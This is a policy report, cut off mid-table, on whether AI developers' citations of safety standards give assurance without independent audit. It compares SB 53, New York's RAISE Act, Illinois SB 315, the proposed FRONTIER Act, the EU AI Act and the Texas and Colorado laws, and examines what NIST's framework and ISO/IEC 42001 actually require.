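# Do cited standards assure AI safety without independent verification?

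## What it means to cite a standard instead of being audited

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), known as SB 53, requires each large developer of the most capable AI models to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. This document describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a model gives expert help to someone building a biological weapon. It must also cover how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer can respond by naming some standards and describing what it has done with them. The clause does not require anyone outside the company to check that description, so readers have to decide how far a named standard counts as evidence that the company has its risks under control.

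Companies in other industries often make claims of this kind, for example by printing a safety mark on an appliance or announcing that they follow an international standard on information security. In some industries the company's own word is enough, while in others an outside body has to check the claim first. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, requires independent laboratories to test children's products, according to Carnahan and Phelps's *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (2018), a primer from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

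### Who makes the claim and who checks it

A standard is a published document, agreed by a recognised body or an industry group, that sets out how something should be done or how it should perform. Some official definitions are narrower. Carnahan and Phelps quote an international definition that requires both consensus and approval by a recognised body. Circular A-119 (OMB, 2016), the White House budget office's guidance to US agencies on using private standards, counts test methods, terminology and management practices as standards but excludes institutional codes of ethics. It reserves the term "voluntary consensus standard" for documents produced through an open and balanced procedure with due process, a route of appeal, and general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity. SB 53 sets no such test for "industry-consensus best practices", so a developer may cite a document that only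 a handful of developers wrote.

Standards also differ in what they require. A performance standard sets a measurable result and a test for it. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a water pipe that must withstand a stated pressure, whatever it is made of. A design standard would instead specify the pipe's metal and diameter. A management-system standard covers how a company plans, documents and reviews its work, and a company can follow it without reaching any particular level of safety.

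Conformity is the fact that a company or product does what a standard requires. It holds or fails to hold whether or not anyone has looked. The usual vocabulary for the looking comes from ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard with the number ISO/IEC 17000, which oddly enough leaves "conformity" itself undefined. ISO sorts the checkers into three parties:

- The first party is the organisation that provides the thing under assessment, or is itself under assessment.
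- A second party has a user's interest in it. Customers belong here, and so do regulators who protect consumers.
- A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

Who controls an audit matters more than who carries it out. If a company hires a consultant to audit it and controls the consultant's work, ISO still classes the audit as first-party. A government inspector may count as a second party while being entirely independent of the company, so not every outside check is a third-party check.

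Self-certification is a company's own declaration that it conforms to a standard, with no outside check before others accept the claim. ISO calls this a "declaration". Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a company or product conforms to a named standard. In an audit, which may precede certification, someone gathers information and judges objectively how far the company meets the requirements. The company's own staff can carry out an audit, so "third-party" is needed to specify an outside one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers, adds a condition about access. Its auditors would have deep and secure access to non-public information when verifying a developer's safety and security claims and judging its practices against relevant standards. In this report, "third-party audit" includes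 that condition. Outsiders who read only what a company has published are doing a review, which is useful but isn't a third-party audit in this sense.

Accreditation is official recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent and independent. Carnahan and Phelps point out that accreditation bodies declare their own conformity to the standard that governs them, although assessors from similar bodies may also examine them. Even a well-built system of outside checks therefore includes a self-declaration near the top.

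Self-certification is not a defect in itself. OMB states no preference between a supplier's declaration and third-party certification. It tells agencies to weigh the risk and consequences of non-compliance against the cost of demonstrating compliance, and to consider the industry's record. Carnahan and Phelps write that declarations generally suit cases where non-conformity would do little harm, where suitable penalties exist, or where bad products can be taken off the market. Catastrophic AI risk fits the first condition poorly, since the California Legislature defines it by incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage. Recall may not work either, because a company cannot withdraw a stolen model, so the case for relying on declarations depends largely on penalties.

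### Two meanings of "incorporating" a standard

In American administrative law, incorporation by reference means that an agency makes someone else's published standard binding by naming it in a regulation. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018) describes the procedure. When the agency proposes the rule, it must summarise the standard and explain how affected people can get it. For the final rule, it must ask the Director of the Federal Register for approval and put a copy on file. According to the current online text of the rules, eCFR's *What is the proper language of incorporation?*, the regulation must give the standard's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number, and state that the publication is a requirement.

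Approval covers only that edition. If the standards body later revises the document, the old edition remains the law until the agency amends its rule. The duty is therefore certain but can become outdated, so OMB asks agencies to review the standards in their regulations every three to five years, or sooner if safety or technical change calls for it.

A government agency also has to consider whether a standard is any good before using it. OMB says the agency should consider, among other things, the level of protection the standard gives, changes in knowledge and technology since its last revision, and whether the agency can enforce it. The agency keeps the power to decide how much risk is acceptable, and it can reject a standard as ineffective and write its own.

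SB 53 uses "incorporating" much more loosely. The developer incorporates standards of its choice into its own framework, and it can adopt only parts of them or leave out the edition. No agency has to find that the selection gives enough protection. The law does require the developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so the reference can still have some legal force, but how much depends on the company's wording. A court can check a promise to carry out every control in a dated edition of a security standard against the facts, but it has very little to check if the framework says only that the company's approach draws on international standards.

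The presumption of conformity lies between the two. Under this rule, following a named standard is voluntary, but anyone who does so counts as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise.

### Adequacy, conformity and verification

In the NIST slides *Self Declaration and Attestation*, Merkel (2021) reduces the subject to four questions: how should the thing perform, how do we know that it does, who says so, and what about next week? For a developer that cites a standard, these can be regrouped into three. Is the standard adequate, so that a company that met it would have made the risk acceptably small? Does the company conform to it? And how would an outsider know, both when the claim is made and later?

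A product can be unsafe even when an independent laboratory has correctly confirmed that it meets a safety standard. Suppose a laboratory confirms that an electric kettle meets a standard, as its maker claims. If the standard covers only the cord, the heating element could still give the user a shock. (Carnahan and Phelps make the same point with a coffee pot.) The maker was honest and the laboratory competent, but the standard was inadequate, so more testing against it would not have revealed the fault.

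Even if the standard covered the whole kettle, including a switch that cuts the power when it boils dry, the factory could change to a cheaper switch that sticks and leave the declaration on the box. The kettle would then not conform, although the standard is good and any laboratory could buy one and find the fault in an afternoon.

Another maker builds a safe kettle to the same good standard. It keeps its test results private, sells only under a contract that forbids testing, and prints a mark on the box that any manufacturer could print. Everything the maker claims is true, and nobody gets a shock. But because shoppers cannot verify the claims, they cannot tell this kettle from the one with the sticking switch, and have no reason to pay more for it or trust it further.

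AI developers resemble this last maker more than one might expect, given that anyone can try their products. Outsiders cannot buy and test the rest of what a framework covers, such as the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the company's internal use of its own systems. Brundage and colleagues argue that public documents seldom reveal the exact conditions of a safety test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They add that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the model and the software around it change.

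Frameworks also contain claims about both the past and the future, and ISO uses separate terms for confirming them. Verification, in its strict sense, confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, while validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An auditor can verify the claim "We ran this test before release" but, even with full access, can only validate the claim "These safeguards will hold against a skilled attacker."

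### When a claim gives assurance

According to ISO, a statement of conformity is meant to assure people that somebody has met the requirements, but it carries no legal guarantee. This describes the statement's purpose but doesn't establish that it works. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, hold that meaningful assurance requires independent access to non-public information. They may well be right, but defining assurance to require such access would settle the question before looking at any evidence. A more neutral test is whether the claim should change what a careful outsider believes about the risk. This leaves open the possibility that a citation alone could provide assurance and that an audit could fail to.

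Suppose an outsider gives probability *p* that a developer conforms to a standard, and puts the chance of a serious accident at *c* if it conforms and *n* if it does not. The outsider's overall estimate of the risk is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*n*. If hearing the developer claim conformity raises *p* to *q*, the estimate falls by (*q* − *p*)(*n* − *c*). The claim therefore provides no assurance if it leaves the probability of conformity unchanged (*q* = *p*) or if the outsider thinks conformity makes no difference to the risk (*n* = *c*).

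As an invented example, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer conforms to a standard, and that the accident risk is 1% if it does and 4% if it does not. The overall estimated risk is then 2.5%. If every conforming developer would cite the standard, and nine in ten of the others would too, a citation raises the probability of conformity only to about 53% and lowers the estimated risk to 2.4%. If some check or penalty deterred all but one in ten non-conforming developers from citing the standard, a citation would raise that probability to about 91% and lower the estimated risk to 1.3%. Whether the standard is adequate is a separate question. If a 1% risk is still too high, the standard is inadequate even when every developer follows it. If following it does not affect the risk, no audit of conformity would change the estimate, however good the audit.

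The calculation does not account for the possibility that a company will try harder to meet a standard after publicly committing to it. If that happens, citing the standard lowers the actual risk as well as an outsider's estimate of it.

Assurance on this view comes in degrees, and Brundage and colleagues similarly grade audits on four levels. Auditors at the lowest level rely heavily on what the company tells them, while those at the highest could rule out significant deception. The two highest levels are not yet feasible.

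How often companies make false claims, and whether outside checks reduce them, are empirical questions that some kinds of evidence answer better than others. Economic theory can show when a firm would gain by overstating its conformity, but not how many firms do. Retests of self-declared claims give an actual error rate, though only for the product and period tested. Comparisons between certified and uncertified firms come closer to measuring the effect of checking, but careful firms may be the ones that seek certificates. Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning inspectors at random, usually in one industry and one place. Case histories of disasters can show how a false or empty claim went undetected, but they cannot give a rate, because nobody holds an inquiry when no disaster occurs. The record of AI developers under their own frameworks bears most directly on SB 53, but it is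 short and much of it comes from the companies themselves.

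## What AI laws ask of developers who cite standards

Lawmakers can make citations of standards more informative by punishing false ones, having someone check them, or having a public body decide which standards are good enough to cite. California and New York rely almost entirely on punishment, while Illinois has added a yearly outside audit that starts in 2028. The European Union has the most elaborate system for approving standards, and for one group of products, a company can avoid an outside check by following an approved standard.

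### California's SB 53

The main duties in SB 53 fall on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that describes their approach to ten subjects, including incorporating standards and using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. For both of these, the duty is to describe an approach, so a developer that seldom uses outside assessors could presumably comply by saying so.

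SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. The committee meant standards for what a disclosure should contain, but the bill does not list acceptable technical standards either.

An earlier version of California's bill, which the committee passed by 10 votes to 0, required independent audits from 2030. Opponents objected, and by September legislators had removed the audit requirement. They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Instead of publishing their risk assessments for internally used models, developers would send the state confidential summaries.

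The main remaining requirement in the text that the California Legislature enacted is that frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

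Suppose a developer's framework commits it to following a named security standard, and the developer announces that it is following the standard. If it has never followed it and its managers know this, the state can sue over both the false statement and the failure to comply with the framework. If the managers had reasonable grounds to believe the announcement, the good-faith exception protects the statement, but it does not seem to protect the failure to comply, because it applies only to the ban on false statements. If the developer does follow the standard, it has broken no rule, even if the standard is weak.

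A developer that finds a standard burdensome can also remove it from its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The public would at least learn that the developer had dropped the commitment, and could judge the reason.

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller ones.

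SB 53 sets up no inspections, so the Attorney General would most likely get evidence of a false citation from an employee. The act protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The published documents may help less, because developers can redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years, so an investigator could still recover it.

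An outside document has more legal force in one part of the act, section 22757.13, which covers reporting safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under subdivisions (h) and (i), the office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as California's and it aims to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. Once a developer declares to the office that it intends to follow that document, it counts as complying with California's section to the extent that it meets the document's requirements, and any failure to meet them violates California law.

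Guidance is ordinarily voluntary, but the declaration makes it enforceable. A public office must also review the text before designating it, and must withdraw the designation if the text stops qualifying. The standards in a framework don't go through this review.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill than California's. Negotiators then replaced much of its text with California's but kept several of New York's own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original figures, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New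 York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

*An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), the bill that carried the final text, has a clause on standards that differs from California's by a few words. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" incorporating standards, while a Californian framework describes how it "approaches" doing so. A strict court might give that difference legal effect. The ban on false statements and its good-faith exception are the same as California's, and the bill does not require an audit. As in California, a developer may follow a designated federal document for incident reports, but it must send the state a copy of each report.

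A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules. It may consider further reporting and publication requirements, so it might ask developers for more detail about the standards they cite. The act does not mention audits among the requirements the office may add.

Illinois went further with SB 315, whose yearly audit has no counterpart in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move away from relying only on compliance that developers report themselves. The bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) dates Governor JB Pritzker's signature to 6 July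 2026, while Latham & Watkins gives 7 July.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies California's clause on standards word for word. From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must have a framework and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the whole section on frameworks. That section bans false statements, so the audit covers false claims to follow a standard.

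To keep the auditor impartial, the act bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars the developer from making the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. It gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require auditors to read these on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

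At the end of the audit, the auditor signs a report covering whether the developer has "substantially complied", any material deviations, the quality of the developer's internal controls and the auditor's conflicts of interest. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The act still leaves some gaps. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, and the act does not provide for a body to license or accredit auditors. The state has a right to see only the redacted report, so officials may not see the passages the company considers most sensitive. Later sections discuss how much such arrangements weaken an audit.

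Illinois, like California, lets a developer comply by following designated federal rules, and in Illinois this can satisfy the entire act. But the state may designate only federal rules that require independent audits at least roughly as strict as its own, so a developer could not avoid the audit by following federal rules that let it certify itself. The penalties match New York's, and failing to have an audit is a violation.

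### Auditing compliance and judging adequacy

An audit like the Illinois one checks whether a developer has followed its own written framework. For example, a framework might commit a company to testing each new model for help with biological weapons by having its own staff ask the model twenty questions. If the auditor confirms that the staff asked all twenty and recorded the answers, the company has complied and the auditor can properly sign. The act does not require the auditor to decide whether the test is any good, and it may be hopeless. Likewise, an auditor can find that a developer has not followed the standard it cites, but has no mandate to find that it cited the wrong one.

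The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in a text dated 22 July, would require both kinds of check. Like the state laws, it starts from a published framework, but it also directs a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Its equivalent of the standards clause refers to widely accepted "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods" rather than "standards". Developers would still choose what to cite, but their frameworks would have to meet the federal minimum.

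The bill would require every large frontier developer to have an annual independent audit of its compliance with its own framework, under rules very close to those in Illinois. A developer counts as "large" if it has at least $1 billion of spending on AI development and more than $50 million of revenue over three years. "Very large" developers, with at least $10 billion of such spending and more than $5 billion of revenue, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary licenses.

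The IVO's task is to judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its risk reduction are adequate. In the invented case above, it could report that twenty questions are too few. It would do so in stages:

1. The IVO sends an assessment to the company and the Under Secretary at least every six months, with any corrections it recommends.
2. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about them.
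3. Within a further seven days the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
4. The company passes this opinion on to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original assessment.

In the bill, "adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both, so the remaining risk need not be small. Two models with the same chance of causing a disaster could therefore get different verdicts because one has greater expected benefits. An IVO would have to estimate the value of benefits such as future medicines as well as the danger of future weapons, and it isn't obvious that a body of safety specialists would be good at this.

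A finding of inadequacy would not by itself bring a fine. The penalties, up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, would apply to failures such as not hiring an IVO, refusing it access or misrepresenting the company's response. The Under Secretary's rules would have to specify when corrective action becomes mandatory. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, who could then order the company to restrict or suspend the model.

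The bill is weaker than the state laws on false statements. Its ban covers only the reports that accompany new models, and only statements that the developer knows to be inaccurate. It would not cover a misleading claim about standards in the framework, though the compliance audit might reveal one.

The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* adds that the bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers in this field, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

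### The European Union's presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, gives approved standards a much more exact legal role. It sets broad requirements for risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight in "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or identify them by their faces. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail.

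The European Commission first asks the European standards bodies to write a standard on a given requirement. When they deliver it, the Commission decides whether it meets the request and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The document is then a harmonised standard with legal effect. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to it is presumed to conform to the act's requirements as far as the standard covers them, so a standard on data quality would give no presumption about human oversight. An international standard that the Commission has not listed gives no presumption of conformity, regardless of who wrote it.

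The provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its name) must next carry out a conformity assessment. Article 43 sets out two main routes. Under internal control, the provider self-certifies after checking its own quality management system, examining its technical file against the requirements, and confirming that its design process and later monitoring match the file. Under the other route, a notified body, which is an outside organisation designated by a member state, assesses the quality management system and the technical file.

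For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the assessment route depends on standards. Under Article 43(1), a provider that has applied the harmonised standards can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. If it has applied them only in part or not at all, or if no such standards exist, it must normally use a notified body. The Commission can write "common specifications" to fill a gap in the standards, and applying those has the same effect. A provider that has followed the harmonised standards in full can therefore assess its own system, and no independent body has to confirm beforehand that it followed them. Of the laws discussed here, this rule comes closest to accepting a cited standard in place of verification.

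Most other high-risk uses on the act's main list, including hiring, credit and education, go through internal control, whether or not the provider has applied any standards. Applying a harmonised standard helps the provider defend its conclusion that the system complies, but the provider still does the checking itself. AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices goes through the assessment that the law on those products already requires. If that law lets a manufacturer skip outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it also applies standards that cover all the AI requirements.

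According to its preamble, the act gives outside certifiers a small role, at least at first, because their experience was in product safety and the risks from AI are different in nature. The Commission may later extend assessment by notified bodies to the other uses on the list.

A provider that assesses itself must also sign a declaration of conformity and keep its file for ten years. National authorities can demand the file, investigate a system on the market, and rebut the presumption of conformity by showing that the system does not meet the requirements. For a large company, fines for breaking the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

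An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses on the main list and the later one to AI inside regulated products. Delays in writing the standards were a major reason for the postponement.

Frontier developers mostly fall under a different part of the act, which covers general-purpose AI models. There they usually cite a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with companies and other interested groups, and which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears, but only the standard gives them a presumption of conformity. A developer that doesn't sign the code, or follow a standard once one exists, must show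 the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models themselves and impose fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. These powers apply whether or not a developer has signed the code, so signing does not prevent an independent check, whereas using a harmonised standard can prevent one for face recognition.

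### Standards as a legal defence in Texas and Colorado

In Texas, a company may not need to cite a standard until the state accuses it of violating the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. The Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain deliberate uses of AI, such as unlawful discrimination and inciting self-harm or crime. To use a standard in its defence, the company must have discovered the violation through its own internal review while substantially complying with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Compliance alone is therefore not enough, although people often describe the Act as a safe harbour for companies that follow NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

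The company needs no certificate, and nobody checks its compliance in advance. Before suing, the Attorney General must give the company 60 days to cure the violation. If the case goes to court, the court would have to decide whether the company substantially complied, presumably on evidence that the company supplies. Cross-examination could then expose a false claim to follow the framework, but this check comes only after the violation, and only if the case gets that far. Penalties run up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure, plus daily penalties if the violation continues.

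The Texas defence refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's document, so it changes whenever NIST revises that document. A federal agency that incorporates a standard must instead specify a particular edition, as the previous section explained. The Texas approach keeps the law up to date without an amendment, but it lets a federal agency change a Texas defence without anyone in Texas deciding whether the new version is adequate.

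Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which dealt with discrimination by high-risk systems, included a similar defence. To use it, a company had to find and cure the violation and otherwise comply with NIST's framework, the international management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent. Legislators delayed the act's start from February to June 2026. Before it took effect, they seem to have replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that lacks the defence.

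### The White House Joint Commitment

In late September 2026, while Congress debated, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, undergo independent audits, and have a board-level committee review internal reports on their controls, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

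CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes the agreement as a set of voluntary safety standards. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball found that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it.

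The companies have since set dates for the commitment, agreeing to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors are thus due before the standards they might audit against. If the companies keep to this timetable, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires any. But no law requires them to keep to it, and a company that later dismissed its auditor would face embarrassment but no fine under the commitment.

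| Law or agreement | What the company cites | Legal effect | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Standards and best practices of its choice | Binding as far as its own framework commits it; designated federal rules can replace state incident reporting | Attorney General, after the event | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
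| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Attorney General, after the event; a new state office can write rules | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, but designated federal rules can replace the whole act if they require audits | Yearly independent auditor, for compliance; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed; frameworks and audits start in 2028 |
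| FRONTIER Act | Widely accepted practices and methods, above a federal minimum | Binding as far as its own framework commits it | Yearly auditor, for compliance; for the largest developers also an IVO, for adequacy | $1 million per violation per day for audit and IVO duties | Bill in Congress |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Harmonised standards | Presumption of conformity; biometric providers may also avoid a notified body | Usually the provider itself; notified bodies in some cases; national authorities later | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
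| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Code of practice | Accepted way to demonstrate compliance, with no presumption | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
| Texas AI governance act | NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework | Defence, if the company's internal review found the violation | Court, if the Attorney General sues | $200,000 per incurable violation, plus daily amounts if it continues | In force since January 2026 |
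| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent | Defence, if the company found and cured the violation | Court, if the Attorney General sued | $20,000 per violation | Apparently replaced before it applied |
| White House Joint Commitment | Control standards due in January 2027 | None | Auditors whom the companies hire | None | Signed September 2026; auditors due by 31 December |

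## What the cited standards require and whether conformity can be checked

SB 53 lets developers choose which standards they cite. Guidance in the National Law Review suggests that companies align their frameworks with NIST's generative AI profile or with ISO/IEC 42001. Both documents cover how an organisation manages risk, but neither sets a safety level that a model must reach.

### NIST's framework and its generative AI profile

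NIST published the first version of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, for voluntary use by any organisation that builds or uses AI. The framework has four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies, responsibilities and the organisation's attitude to risk.
- **Map** means working out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
- **Measure** covers testing the system and tracking the risks.
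- **Manage** means deciding what to do about those risks, including whether to release the system at all.

NIST divides the functions into 72 outcomes that an organisation managing AI well should achieve. An organisation meets Map 1.5, for example, when it has decided and written down how much risk it will tolerate. It meets Measure 2.6 when it has shown that the system is safe to deploy and that the remaining risk is within that tolerance.

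NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation may tolerate. One developer could accept a 1-in-100 yearly chance that its model helps to cause a disaster, another could accept only 1 in 100,000, and both could stay within their tolerance. NIST also provides no scoring rule. It expects organisations to choose the outcomes that suit them, does not say how many are enough, and does not certify organisations.

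The generative AI profile, added by NIST in July 2024, is more specific. It covers twelve risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions. One is to test regularly whether people can bypass a system's safety measures. A developer that never did this could hardly claim to follow the profile. But NIST doesn't specify how skilled the testers should be or how many successful attacks are too many.

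This is reasonable because the document has to serve hospitals and banks as well as frontier developers, and no single pass mark would suit them all. But it means an outsider learns very little from the claim "we follow NIST's framework" unless the developer also states which outcomes it chose and what tolerance it set.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Unlike NIST's framework, it sets requirements that a company can fail to meet, so an outside body can certify that a company meets them.

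Clauses 4 to 10 require the company to define what its management system covers, get senior managers to commit to it, plan for risks, provide trained people, carry out the plan, review the results and correct what went wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, such as documenting how the company tests its systems. The company can leave some out if it justifies doing so.

The company makes two of the most important decisions itself. Clause 4.3 requires it to set the scope of the management system, which might include a public chatbot but exclude models that only its own researchers use. Clause 6.1 requires it to set the criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. A certifier checks that these criteria exist and that the company applies them, but the standard gives no figure to compare them with.

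A certificate therefore means that auditors examined a sample of records, talked to staff, and found that the management system met the requirements within its stated scope at the time. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, requires certifiers to allow enough time for each audit and to use auditors who know enough about AI to judge what they see. These rules should make certificates more reliable as evidence of conformity, but they don't make the requirements for the audited company any stricter.

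Anthropic holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman Compliance, a certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, and hopes it will give the public further assurance of its commitment to AI safety. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes the company's accredited certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate establishes that Anthropic has an organised way of making and reviewing its rules for dangerous models. That is worth knowing, but a reader could easily take "independent validation" to mean more than this, namely that outsiders have judged the rules good enough.

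### Guidance written for frontier AI

General standards also lag behind AI development. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a comparison of risk-management standards with developers' own frameworks, notes that the standards predate general-purpose AI and that their publishers update them less often. ISO normally reviews a standard every five years, while Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) was the company's fourth version in two years.

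The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, publishes guidance that deals directly with frontier models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's technical reports cover topics such as setting capability thresholds, testing for dangerous abilities and choosing safeguards. They are probably the most natural candidates for the "industry-consensus best practices" in SB 53. But they mostly describe members' practices and options, so an auditor would find little in them to mark as met or failed.

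The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice is more demanding. It contains ten commitments, divided into numbered measures. Signatories must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, according to the extracts in METR (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) summarises Measure 2.1 as requiring a structured process for identifying risks. Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they have searched and found nobody suitable.

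An outsider can check some requirements of the code's Measure 4.1 more easily than others. A signatory must define tiers for each risk, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the conditions: the tiers must be based on what models can do, they must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Anyone can see whether a published framework has tiers, but it is harder to tell whether they are measurable. OpenAI's key threshold for biological weapons is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's is help that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale". A trial could measure how much better novices do with a model than without it, but neither threshold specifies how large an improvement would meet it.

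The European standards that could carry a presumption of conformity are a separate project. JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing them for the AI Act's high-risk systems. The European Commission requested them in 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management, so it too is mainly about how a company organises its work. Even the finished set will offer little to a frontier developer looking for a standard on biological weapons, because the Commission didn't ask JTC 21 to cover that subject.

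### A worked example: safeguards against biological weapons

Suppose a developer's framework contains the sentence "We manage our safeguards against biological weapons in line with ISO/IEC 42001." The most relevant clause is 8.3, which requires a company to carry out its plan for treating AI risks and verify that the plan works. To check this claim, an auditor would have to trace the plan back through the earlier clauses under which the company made it.

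The developer needs its own criteria, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* offers realistic ones. Meta's example uses BioTIER, a set of questions about information that could support biological weapons development. To be acceptable for release, a high-risk model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of attack. Meta says it may raise these figures where the risk is greater. The imaginary developer adopts the same figures for a test of 500 questions.

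| Clause of ISO/IEC 42001 | Evidence that would satisfy an auditor | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3, scope | A document stating that the system covers the public chatbot | How the company handles models that only its staff use |
| 6.1.1, risk criteria | A signed policy with the 80% and 40% thresholds | Whether a model that only just passes is safe enough |
| 6.1.2, risk assessment | A dated study of how a novice might misuse the model | Whether the study missed an easier route |
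| 6.1.3, risk treatment | A plan for refusal training and filters, with managers' approval of the remaining risk | Whether much better safeguards were available |
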